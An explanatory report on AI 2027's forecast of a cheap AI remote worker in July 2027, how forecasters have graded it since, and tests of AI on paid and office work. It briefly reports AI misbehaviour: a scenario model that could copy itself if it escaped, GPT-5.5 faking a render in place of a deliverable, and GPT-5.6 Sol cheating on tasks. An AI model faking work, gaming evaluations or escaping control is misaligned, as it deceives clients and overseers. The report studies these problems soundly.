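# AI 2027's forecast for July 2027: a cheap AI remote worker released to the public

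## What the forecast says and how its authors reached it

On 3 April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how artificial intelligence might develop. It starts in mid-2025 and reaches superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every mental task, by the end of 2027. Most of the story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands in for whichever American AI developer is ahead. The authors invented it to avoid singling out a real firm, and they place its competitors three to nine months behind.

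The chapter for July 2027 is titled "The Cheap Remote Worker". A remote worker here is an AI that does the job of an employee who works entirely on a computer. In July, the company OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most mental work as well as people can) and releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of its best internal model. Most of the chapter, which is about a page long, describes what happens outside the company once people and businesses can use the model.

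### Authors and method

Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher who wrote a similar scenario in 2021, "What 2026 Looks Like". Kokotajlo and colleagues say it foresaw export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, but got many other things wrong. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them engaging.

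They wrote the scenario in chronological order, starting with the period up to mid-2025, then asking what would happen next and writing the following period, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped it and started again, many times. For their guesses, they drew on trend extrapolation, about 25 tabletop exercises (role-playing games in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments), and comments from more than 100 readers. The scenario has two endings, one in which the race to superintelligence continues and one in which OpenBrain slows down. The July 2027 forecast is part of both versions because they split only after that month.

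The team reached its dates in a less orderly way than the method suggests, according to Lifland in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). It worked out its figures for computing power early and used them in the story. It forecast when each milestone would arrive later, mostly to explain reasoning it had already used, because moving the story by a year would have meant a great deal of rewriting. The year 2027 came from Kokotajlo's own median when the writing started in 2024. He thought then that AIs were already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, that companies had hardly begun to train them for such tasks, and that no benchmark he could extrapolate would last beyond 2027.

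*AI 2027*'s choice of July 2027 is a judgement by a few well-informed people. One of them told a reader that the team had formed its views, and mostly finished writing, before METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its well-known graph of the length of coding tasks that AIs can complete. The team used the graph afterwards in its supporting research, though many readers assume that the date came from it.

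### From Agent-1-mini to Agent-3

The July forecast builds on a short series of earlier AI models. In early 2026 OpenBrain releases Agent-1, which codes well but struggles with long tasks. In late 2026 it releases Agent-1-mini, which is ten times cheaper and easier to adapt to particular uses. By then AI has started to take some jobs, and the market for junior software engineers is in turmoil.

In January 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-2, a model that is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running AI experiments. It triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress (improvements in training methods, as opposed to gains from buying more chips). OpenBrain doesn't release the model to the public. It cites the danger, since its safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped, but Kokotajlo and colleagues add that the company also wants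 to focus on its own research.

Agent-3 follows in March. It is a "superhuman coder", a term *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines by two conditions. With 5% of its computing budget, a company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent must finish the coding work in AI research 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3. Algorithmic progress is four times faster than it would be without AI, and by June it is ten times faster, or most of a year's progress every month. In May, OpenBrain still has no near-term plans to release Agent-2 or Agent-3.

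From late 2026 until July 2027, the public has nothing from OpenBrain newer than the Agent-1 family, while the company moves two generations ahead. Much of the shock in the July chapter comes from the public seeing that progress all at once.

### The July claims

The chapter contains eight claims that a reader could later check against events.

1. Rival American companies release AIs that approach OpenBrain's automated coder of January. That leaves them about six months behind, in the middle of the range the authors assumed. They see that they are losing and push for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain, but the company has enough support from the President to prevent it.

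2. OpenBrain responds by announcing AGI and releasing Agent-3-mini, which is less capable than Agent-3 but ten times cheaper, and still better than the typical OpenBrain employee. The authors attach no test to the word AGI here. For that half of the claim, a company's announcement would be enough.

3. Investors pour billions into "wrapper" startups, firms whose product is largely an interface to someone else's model. New apps and business software flood the market, and almost every white-collar profession has several credible startups promising to disrupt it.

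4. Companies have nearly stopped hiring new programmers, while consultants who help businesses integrate AI have never had a better time. This is a claim about new hires. The chapter has no mass dismissals in it, and even later in the story, when AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, the authors keep unemployment within its historic range.

5. The public dislikes all this. OpenBrain's net approval, the share who approve minus the share who disapprove, stands at −35%: 25% approve, 60% disapprove and 15% are unsure. Most people still think of AI as a plot by big technology companies to take their jobs.

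6. Ten per cent of Americans, most of them young, consider an AI "a close friend".

7. Studios make polished video games, with lifelike characters and excellent dialogue, in only a month.

8. Outside evaluators get Agent-3-mini one week before release and find it extremely dangerous. One of them fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on publicly available data about biological weapons, which OpenBrain had removed from the original training material, and it then gives amateurs alarmingly effective help. The model does resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, so terrorists get little use out of it while it runs on OpenBrain's own servers.

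The last claim is less reassuring than it may sound, because the safety of the release depends on OpenBrain's computer security. Customers who reach the model through OpenBrain's servers can only send it prompts, but anyone with the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could retrain it as the evaluator did. In the story, the government believes that terrorists with the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. Chinese spies had already stolen the weights of Agent-2 in February.

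Some of the claims are also easier to score precisely than others. A pollster could settle the fifth and sixth. "Nearly stopped" and "billions" have no clear threshold, and investors were already spending billions on AI when the authors wrote the forecast.

### What "ten times cheaper" means

The chapter compares the cost of Agent-3-mini with that of Agent-3, not with a human salary, as its title might suggest. It gives no price in dollars.

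Figures from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) and the scenario allow a rough comparison between Agent-3's cost and a human wage. *Compute Forecast* has the leading company spend $20 billion on computing in the first quarter of 2027 and use 6% of its computing power, worth about $1.2 billion, to run AIs that do research. The scenario equates Agent-3's copies in March with 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, or 1.5 million at normal speed. This works out to about $800 per coder per quarter. That figure covers the company's chip costs, not the price OpenBrain would charge customers, but it shows that Agent-3 already costs far less to run than a person costs to employ in the scenario. Agent-3-mini then costs a tenth as much as Agent-3.

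OpenBrain lowers the cost by distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers to a great many tasks. The smaller model needs less computation for each word it generates, so it is cheaper and usually faster to run, but it loses some ability. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare Agent-3's running costs to those of a model with roughly 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). If cost were proportional to size, Agent-3-mini would be equivalent to a model with about 1 trillion parameters.

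A footnote in *AI 2027* explains that OpenBrain wants a model that is efficient to run, so that public use does not become a bottleneck for its internal work. The company gains more from using its chips for research than for serving customers. Dean projects that external use will fall from a third of the leading company's computing power in 2024 to 18% in the third quarter of 2027, while internal workloads other than training take 57%. Because the company's total stock of chips grows so quickly, that smaller share is still equivalent to around 2 million Nvidia H100s. A model that costs a tenth as much to run lets the same chips serve about ten times as many requests. Dean also expects revenue to shift towards corporate customers as the main product changes from a chatbot to a "drop-in remote worker service", though he calls this part of his work a best guess, not an informed forecast.

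A tenfold fall in price over the four months from March to July is faster than the trend the scenario cites. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that the price of reaching any fixed level of capability falls about 50-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold fall would take 12 × ln 10 / ln 50 months, or about seven. In four months the price would fall by a factor of 50^(4/12), or about 3.7, which leaves a further factor of about 2.7 to explain.

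Part of the explanation is that Agent-3-mini is weaker than Agent-3, so its lower price does not buy the same capability. Another part may be that research in the story is running four to ten times faster, which should also bring savings sooner. AI 2027 does not say how much each contributes. Agent-1-mini roughly fits the ordinary trend without either explanation, since it arrives in late 2026, well over half a year after Agent-1's release.

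### Better than which employee?

"Better than the typical OpenBrain employee" is a high standard because OpenBrain is a leading AI company, and its staff are far more skilled at AI research than the average office worker. But OpenBrain has also trained its models hardest on AI research, which makes the standard easier for them to meet. A model could beat a typical OpenBrain engineer at engineering and still be mediocre at bookkeeping.

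A reader objected that AI abilities are too uneven for such a model to replace most employees in other fields. One of the authors replied that Agent-3-mini would more likely match the median employee or fall below it at remote jobs outside AI research, while still being quite capable. This claim is much weaker than what many people take from the chapter. It also means that whether the name "remote worker" fits depends on how well the model does a range of jobs for which the July text gives no measure of performance.

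### How sure the authors were

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe much of the scenario as guesswork, and they include an appendix on why their uncertainty grows substantially after 2026. Through 2026, they mostly extended straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027, AI in the scenario speeds up the research that produces better AI, and small forecasting errors compound. They thought the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to about five times slower or faster than written. At a fifth of the pace, the six months from January to July would take thirty months, and Agent-3-mini would be released in July 2029. At five times the pace, it would be released in early February 2027.

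The year in AI 2027's title was the one Kokotajlo and colleagues thought most likely (their mode), not the date by which they thought the event as likely as not to have happened (their median). The two differ when a forecast has a long tail. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 and 2029 15% each, and spreads the other 50% over the decades after. The most likely year is then 2027, but the median is the end of 2029. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the front page in November 2025 to clear up confusion about this, and they have revised their forecasts since.

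At publication, the authors' median forecasts for the arrival of a superhuman coder ranged from 2028 to 2030. In the supplement, Lifland gave a median of 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to beyond 2050. Nikola Jurkovic, who co-wrote the supplement but did not work on the scenario, gave a median of 2028 and a range from 2026 to 2040. Three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch had a combined median of 2033.

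These dates are for the equivalent of Agent-3, which has to exist before anyone can distil it. By their own medians, the authors thought the July events were more likely than not to come late. Lifland told AXRP that progress both before and after the coder depends on how much capability each unit of research and computing yields, so if the coder takes longer than expected, the stage after it probably will too.

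Lifland said the team wanted the story to be as believable as such a detailed story could be. The team tried to choose the likeliest course on the big questions, then filled in specifics it knew to be individually unlikely, such as a poll figure of −35% or a one-month video game. These are concrete guesses for others to argue with. The team also avoided picking the most probable event every time. If something wild has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always leaves it out will produce a history that is too calm. Even if each of the eight July claims had a 70% chance, all eight would come true together only about 6% of the time if they were independent. They are not independent, since a late Agent-3 would delay most of them at once.

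## How readers and forecasters have judged it

In 2025 an AI safety researcher went through the scenario month by month and wrote down what they would have predicted instead. They thought humanity was most likely to lose control of AI in 2028, slightly later than the scenario's date of late 2027. For July 2027, they disagreed with the scenario mainly about what companies would sell and how the public would react.

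The researcher expected a more confused summer than the July chapter describes. The best models would cost thousands of dollars a month to run at full strength, and most people would not pay that. Instead, they would watch demonstrations, some possibly faked, alongside others showing how stupid the models can be. A few games built around AI would sell well and cause arguments, but studios would still make most big-budget games largely by hand.

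One of the scenario's authors replied to the point about price, saying the team agreed that the best performance would take very high spending but projected that fairly high ability would be cheap by July. The researcher accepted this, and added that such models would probably arrive slightly late because of bottlenecks and random disruptions.

The effect of cheap access on public opinion remained in dispute. In the July chapter, the public largely believes that AI can take its jobs and resents it. The researcher thought people would instead disagree about whether AI is any good. Many would ignore the model, or look at what it can't do and assume AI would never get much better. Others would be good at prompting and pay for the expensive models, and each group would think the other insane. Uneven abilities would make this worse, since anyone who sees AI excel at mathematics and code can say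 computers were always good at those things.

The researcher also expected companies to keep releasing their best models, because they need releases to attract staff and investors. The researcher predicted that an AI like Agent-2 would be on sale by about May 2027 and that no company would have a clear lead. Events so far have fit the prediction about the lead. In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the lead among the top American companies at zero to two months, compared with three to nine in the scenario. A commenter under that review guessed that the public was getting the best coding models only about a month after the companies' own staff. If gaps stay that short, the July release would be much less of a shock, because customers would already have used each earlier model.

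### Whether businesses would adopt it that fast

A broader objection is that technology spreads slowly however good it is. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of this argument in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They argue that people and organisations can only change so fast, so decades can pass between an invention and its full economic effect. If they are right, most companies would still be hiring programmers in autumn 2027 even if a model as good as Agent-3-mini went on sale that July.

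Someone can hold this view and still expect powerful AI soon. One forecaster gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, defined as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge jobs. The forecaster gave only even odds that AI would actually be doing half of those jobs within ten years of that point. Spread evenly, that would be 5% of knowledge jobs a year.

Defenders of the scenario reply that society already lags behind in it. AI speeds up research inside one company, which doesn't need customers for that, and the outside world has only months to react. The remote worker also partly answers the objection, because an AI that reads the same messages and uses the same software as an employee requires fewer changes to a business than a new machine that needs a new factory around it. But this reply works only if the model can do the whole job. If it does 80% of a job well, someone has to redesign the job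 around the rest, which is slow.

The first year gave some support to each side. The scenario predicted that in 2025 AI personal assistants would struggle to catch on while coding agents started to transform programming, and AI Futures Project judged both predictions broadly right. Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, was bringing in over $500 million a year by September 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) put the figure above $2.5 billion by April 2026.

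Total revenue has also grown faster than the scenario assumed. OpenAI reached about $20 billion in annualised revenue at the end of 2025, compared with the $18 billion predicted for the leading company. The scenario predicts $55 billion for 2026, which is 2.75 times OpenAI's starting point. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Threefold growth would take OpenAI to $60 billion by the end of 2026. Todd estimated that revenue across the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026.

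OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the leading company's in AI 2027. A member of the scenario team later told a reader that valuations had caught up and were roughly on trend. The reader was unconvinced because OpenAI was then valued at about $852 billion, compared with the scenario's $2.5 trillion for 2026.

Revenue is decent evidence against the strongest version of the slow-adoption argument, because customers are already paying these sums. It is weaker evidence for an AI remote worker, because a company that buys a coding agent to help its programmers adds as much to the total as one that buys the agent to replace them.

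### The authors' own grading

AI 2027's dates were not far from those on the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold in 2025, where the most likely time for AGI was around the end of 2027 and the median was 2031. Its authors have since published several rounds of results and new forecasts, with dates moving both earlier and later.

AI Futures Project mainly measures the pace of progress, which is how fast reality moves compared with the story. A pace of 1 means on schedule, and 0.5 means half as fast. When it graded the 2025 predictions, it found that progress on the quantitative ones was at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace and that most of the qualitative ones were on pace.

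The 65% figure depends a lot on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the fifteen were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule, so the team averaged by category to keep those seven from dominating the result. A plain average of all fifteen is 75%, and the median is 84%.

Benchmarks lowered the result. The scenario has AI scoring 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Such comparisons can depend heavily on which forecast is used. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AIs can complete with 80% reliability was 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the authors' 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they had published, which contained an error.

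By August 2026, the scenario looked more accurate than it had earlier. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that real events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

These percentages imply dates for the July chapter. July 2027 is 27 months after AI 2027's publication in April 2025, so if events move at a constant fraction *p* of the forecast's pace, the chapter's events would happen 27/*p* months after publication.

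| Pace | Where the figure comes from | Months from April 2025 | July 2027 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Top of the August 2026 range | 30 | October 2027 |
| 75% | Plain average, early 2026 | 36 | April 2028 |
| 70% | Bottom of the August 2026 range | 38.6 | June 2028 |
| 65% | Main result, early 2026 | 41.5 | September 2028 |

The weak point in this calculation is its assumption of a constant pace. At 80% of the story's pace, the world had covered about 13 of the 27 months by mid-August 2026. It would cover the other 14 by October 2027 if it then matched the story's pace, or by late January 2028 if it stayed at 80%. AI Futures Project also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would push the date later. With that adjustment, its estimate for when the story's climb from automated coding to superintelligence would start moved from late 2027 to mid-2028.

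The team forecasts milestones separately from this grading. In 2026 its main milestone was the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he had been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and had cut the length of task he thought such a coder must manage from three years of human work to one. That cut removes about 1.6 doublings in task length, or a little over six months at his estimate of four months per doubling.

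In August the authors added a method based on uplift, meaning how many times faster people work with AI help than without it. They assumed that the gain above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the gain, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028.

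Kokotajlo's overall median was November 2027, earlier than Halstead's (January 2029) and Lifland's (January 2030). Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. The three had worked on the same model with the same data, but their medians spanned more than two years.

### The November 2026 update

METR staff then worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the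 current acceleration.

The doubling comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. On Anthropic's version, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analysis methods give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when every developer's models are included. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

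Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers.

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) compared METR's result with the scenario in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and estimated that AI was speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold. A rough calculation gives the same figure, since progress at 1.9 times the old rate is a gain of 0.9, and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7. The scenario does not reach that speed-up until April 2027, about five months later. Speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold is also a much larger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because research needs computing power for experiments as well as staff.

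The result surprised Kokotajlo and his co-authors. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up this large by November had less than a 4% chance even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one. They now all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. This means an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at 50%.

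They estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research it had automated gave late 2027. Employees' reports of how much faster AI made them gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate, the median fell to February 2027. Several of these methods rely on data from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

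Lifland and colleagues also made a forecast more relevant to the remote worker, giving a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Agent-3-mini could be far less capable than that and still fit the scenario, since one of the scenario's authors expected no more from it than a median employee's work outside AI research.

The August estimate put reality at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, while the November estimate put it five months ahead of the scenario. The two differ partly because they measure different things. The August figure describes how far the world had come since April 2025 on a range of measures, and the November figure describes how much AI was speeding up research at a single company. Overall progress can be behind schedule even when AI is speeding up research more than the scenario predicted. The data also changed, since METR's work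 at Anthropic had only just begun when the August figure came out.

Neither figure gives a date for a cheap public release. Subtracting five months from July 2027 would put Agent-3-mini in February 2027, but that assumes the rest of the story moves at the same pace as the research. A company would still have to train a smaller model, find the chips to serve it and decide that selling it was worth the risk. A superhuman researcher that stayed inside a company, as Agent-2 does in the story, would fulfil the November forecast but not the July one.

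### How others took the update

Several forecasters revised their views in the same direction as AI 2027's authors. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) found strong reason to expect automated AI research sooner, and moderate reason to expect progress to keep accelerating from there until superintelligence.

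In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thought that some people were overreacting. He also thought that anyone surprised by METR's result should have believed the companies' own accounts months earlier.

Tadepalli, who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, makes the most detailed case against the update in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). Tadepalli disputes the share of the acceleration that METR credits to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a large cause, but not faster growth in the compute used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In one model of AI research, doubling the growth rate of experimental compute would speed up overall progress 1.24-fold with no extra help from AI.

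Tadepalli also doubted the very large speed-ups that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls, which reached twelvefold in October. Under the same model, raising AI's contribution to overall progress to about 1.6-fold requires each researcher to work seven times faster. At that level, Anthropic should rather lose 98% of its researchers than its frontier AI. OpenAI gave its own researchers a similar choice, and the median respondent would give up only 40% of headcount. Tadepalli calculated that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3-fold.

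That last comparison is less damaging than it looks, because OpenAI asked what researchers would give up to have the newest models instead of GPT-5.2, an older model, so the answer leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave them. METR also treated the staff polls as very loose evidence. The polls bear on what caused the acceleration, while the estimate that progress has doubled comes from benchmark scores. The point about experimental compute is harder to answer from outside Anthropic. If it is right, the 1.7 figure is too high and the lead is shorter than five months.

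Google DeepMind's recovery raises a different doubt, about whether AI help with research lets one company pull away, as it does for OpenBrain in the scenario. DeepMind's Gemini 4 models caught up with the leaders on public benchmarks in the autumn of 2026, though most observers, including Tadepalli, had assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic had better internal models to help them. Tadepalli took the recovery as evidence that AI's help with research does not yet decide who is ahead, but granted that a gap between the companies' internal models probably remains.

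Tadepalli's most relevant objection for a remote worker is that progress in AI research may not carry over to other work. People who expect slow progress often accept that AI may soon automate AI research, but argue that other work will hold it back because data from other fields is hard to collect. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks at an AI company, so its findings give them no reason to change their minds. An AI could become the best researcher at Anthropic while other companies still had no AI that could run their accounts department.

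## Tests of AI on paid work, and what the models cost

Freelance work is a convenient test of an AI remote worker because a client sends a brief, gets back a finished product and decides whether to accept it. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from real freelance projects to measure how often an AI agent can do the whole job.

### The Remote Labor Index

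Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues bought most of their material for *Remote Labor Index* (2025) from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. They kept 240 projects in 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, including architecture, product design, data analysis and game development. Each project has a brief, the files needed for the work, and the product a professional delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because some projects took over 100 hours or cost over $10,000. In total, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000.

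Three trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. They agree 94.4% of the time, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI passes.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports automation rates of 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

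Some reports, including one in the newsletter Import AI (2026), give Fable 5's score as 16.1%, but that was a partial result. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, evaluators could judge only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. Thirty-five successes out of 218 make 16.1%, and 38 out of 240 make 15.8%, so 15.8% is the complete score. It is still imprecise because there were so few projects. Treating them as a random sample gives a 95% range of about 12% to 21%.

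The July results also predate GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, so 15.8% is probably too low for the models now on sale.

Part of the sixfold rise came from giving the agents more time and resources. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. Agents now have up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticises their work. The spending limit has risen from $30 to $50 a project, and to $150 for Fable 5. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 3.75% even though it had more time and software than the first agents, so most of the rise probably came from the models.

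The failures are often basic. Scale Labs found that about 46% of the early ones involved amateurish quality and 36% involved incomplete work, such as missing files or videos that stopped too soon. Fable 5 does better, but the Center for AI Safety thinks a client would reject all three of the Fable 5 projects it displayed. One was an engagement ring that looked good at first but had flaws in its prongs.

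GPT-5.5 produced a crude 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to fake the realistic picture that was supposed to show it. A client would have to open the 3D file to notice. GPT-5.5's successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, may be no more trustworthy. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that METR caught it cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same environment. Employers who have to check for such cheating save less than they would expect from the automation rate.

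An AI judge built to do the index's grading scored newer models too high. It had been adjusted until it matched human verdicts on older models, but it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9% and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, two to three times what people gave them. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. The Center for AI Safety thinks the judge failed because assessing a product requires operating the software that made it, which is where current agents are weakest.

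Forecasts such as AI 2027's rely on the length of coding tasks that AIs can complete. But on the Remote Labor Index, agents do no worse on projects that took people longer. They finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly. Rapid progress towards longer coding tasks therefore gives little idea of when AI will be able to do the rest of remote work.

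### What the index leaves out

Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require dealing with people, such as tutoring and customer service, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Every project is also self-contained, so none requires working in a team, remembering what a client wanted last month or keeping a job going for a year. An employee does all of these, so even a perfect score would not show that AI could replace one.

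The choice of projects also makes the score lower than it would be for typical office work. Evaluators had to be able to judge the product by looking or listening, so the selection leans towards design, video, audio and 3D work, which AI models are generally worse at than text. The index excludes back-end programming, which might have suited the models better. Because the agents work on Linux, they can't use Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360 and have to use free alternatives.

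### Tests of office work

OpenAI's GDPval test involves much more writing and research. OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP and picked 44 occupations in them that involve a lot of computer work. Experts then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a quote for a customer. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the better one or call a tie.

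GPT-5.2 Pro had the top GDPval score in February 2026, at 74%. Experts preferred its work 60% of the time and called a tie another 14%. The standard GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval but only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, though at a lower reasoning setting. How close AI appears to be to doing remote work depends on which kind of work is considered.

Newer GDPval scores are harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, runs its own version, on which Claude Opus 5 scored 1861 points, over 100 more than Fable 5, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. These are Elo points, which are based on head-to-head comparisons. On the usual scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. When Brand and Burnham described this version in February, an AI was the judge and the comparisons included no human work, so the ratings could rank models but not show whether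 any had caught up with professionals.

GDPval's tasks are also tidier than real office work. Each one comes with all the information the AI needs and nothing extra, and the AI can't ask questions or get feedback partway through. Brand and Burnham expect a model that does well on such tests to help with separate tasks, but doubt that it could take over a whole job. They expect people to spend more of their day planning, delegating and checking.

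Software agents have kept improving since these tests. MindStudio, a software vendor, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step office workflows, compared with 18.1% for its predecessor. The newer model also finished a set of computer-use tasks in about 40 minutes, compared with 75 minutes for the older one.

Epoch ran the test most like the one the July chapter implies, using real tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two that lead Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch's researchers are skilled, so its standard is probably higher than the average office's, and OpenBrain's would be too.

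### How much AI helps the people who use it

Comparing AI with an AI company's own staff is harder, because most of the evidence is about how much AI helps people with their work, and that help can be large even if the AI can't finish any task alone.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, describe a METR experiment with 57 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The ten developers who had taken part in an earlier study needed 18% less time with AI, making them about 1.2 times as fast. The 47 new recruits needed 4% less time, making them about 1.04 times as fast. Both results are consistent with AI having no effect.

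METR thinks these figures are too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30–50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty by hand. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most.

Anthropic's staff reported far more in an internal survey in April 2026. The geometric mean of their answers was 4 times, according to Lifland and colleagues. A geometric mean limits the influence of a few huge answers. For example, the geometric mean of 1, 4 and 16 is 4, while the ordinary average is 7.

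Some of the gap between 1.04 and 4 is probably real. METR began collecting its data in August 2025, eight months before the Anthropic survey, and models improved a lot in between. Its volunteers were also working on code they knew well, so AI had less to add. Anthropic's employees use AI constantly and work where the newest models are made.

The rest comes from how the two groups measured uplift. METR timed tasks, while Anthropic asked people for their impressions, which METR's earlier study had found can be quite unreliable. Lifland and colleagues also think Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their uplift. People also tend to think about speed, when it is more useful to ask how much more valuable their work has become. When METR (2026) asked about both in a survey, the median answer was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value. If AI lets someone build a chart in an hour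 instead of a day, they are working much faster, but they might never have bothered with the chart without AI.

Anthropic estimated a smaller speedup for its research as a whole than its staff reported for themselves. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company said publicly in August that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a similar pattern outside AI companies, in a study where developers with AI wrote much more code but did not release as much new software.

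METR has since tried a design that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. In a pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training script, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The speed-up over working without AI should be larger, since the comparison group also used AI. But the pilot tested only one task, which suits AI well because results can be measured by timing the script.

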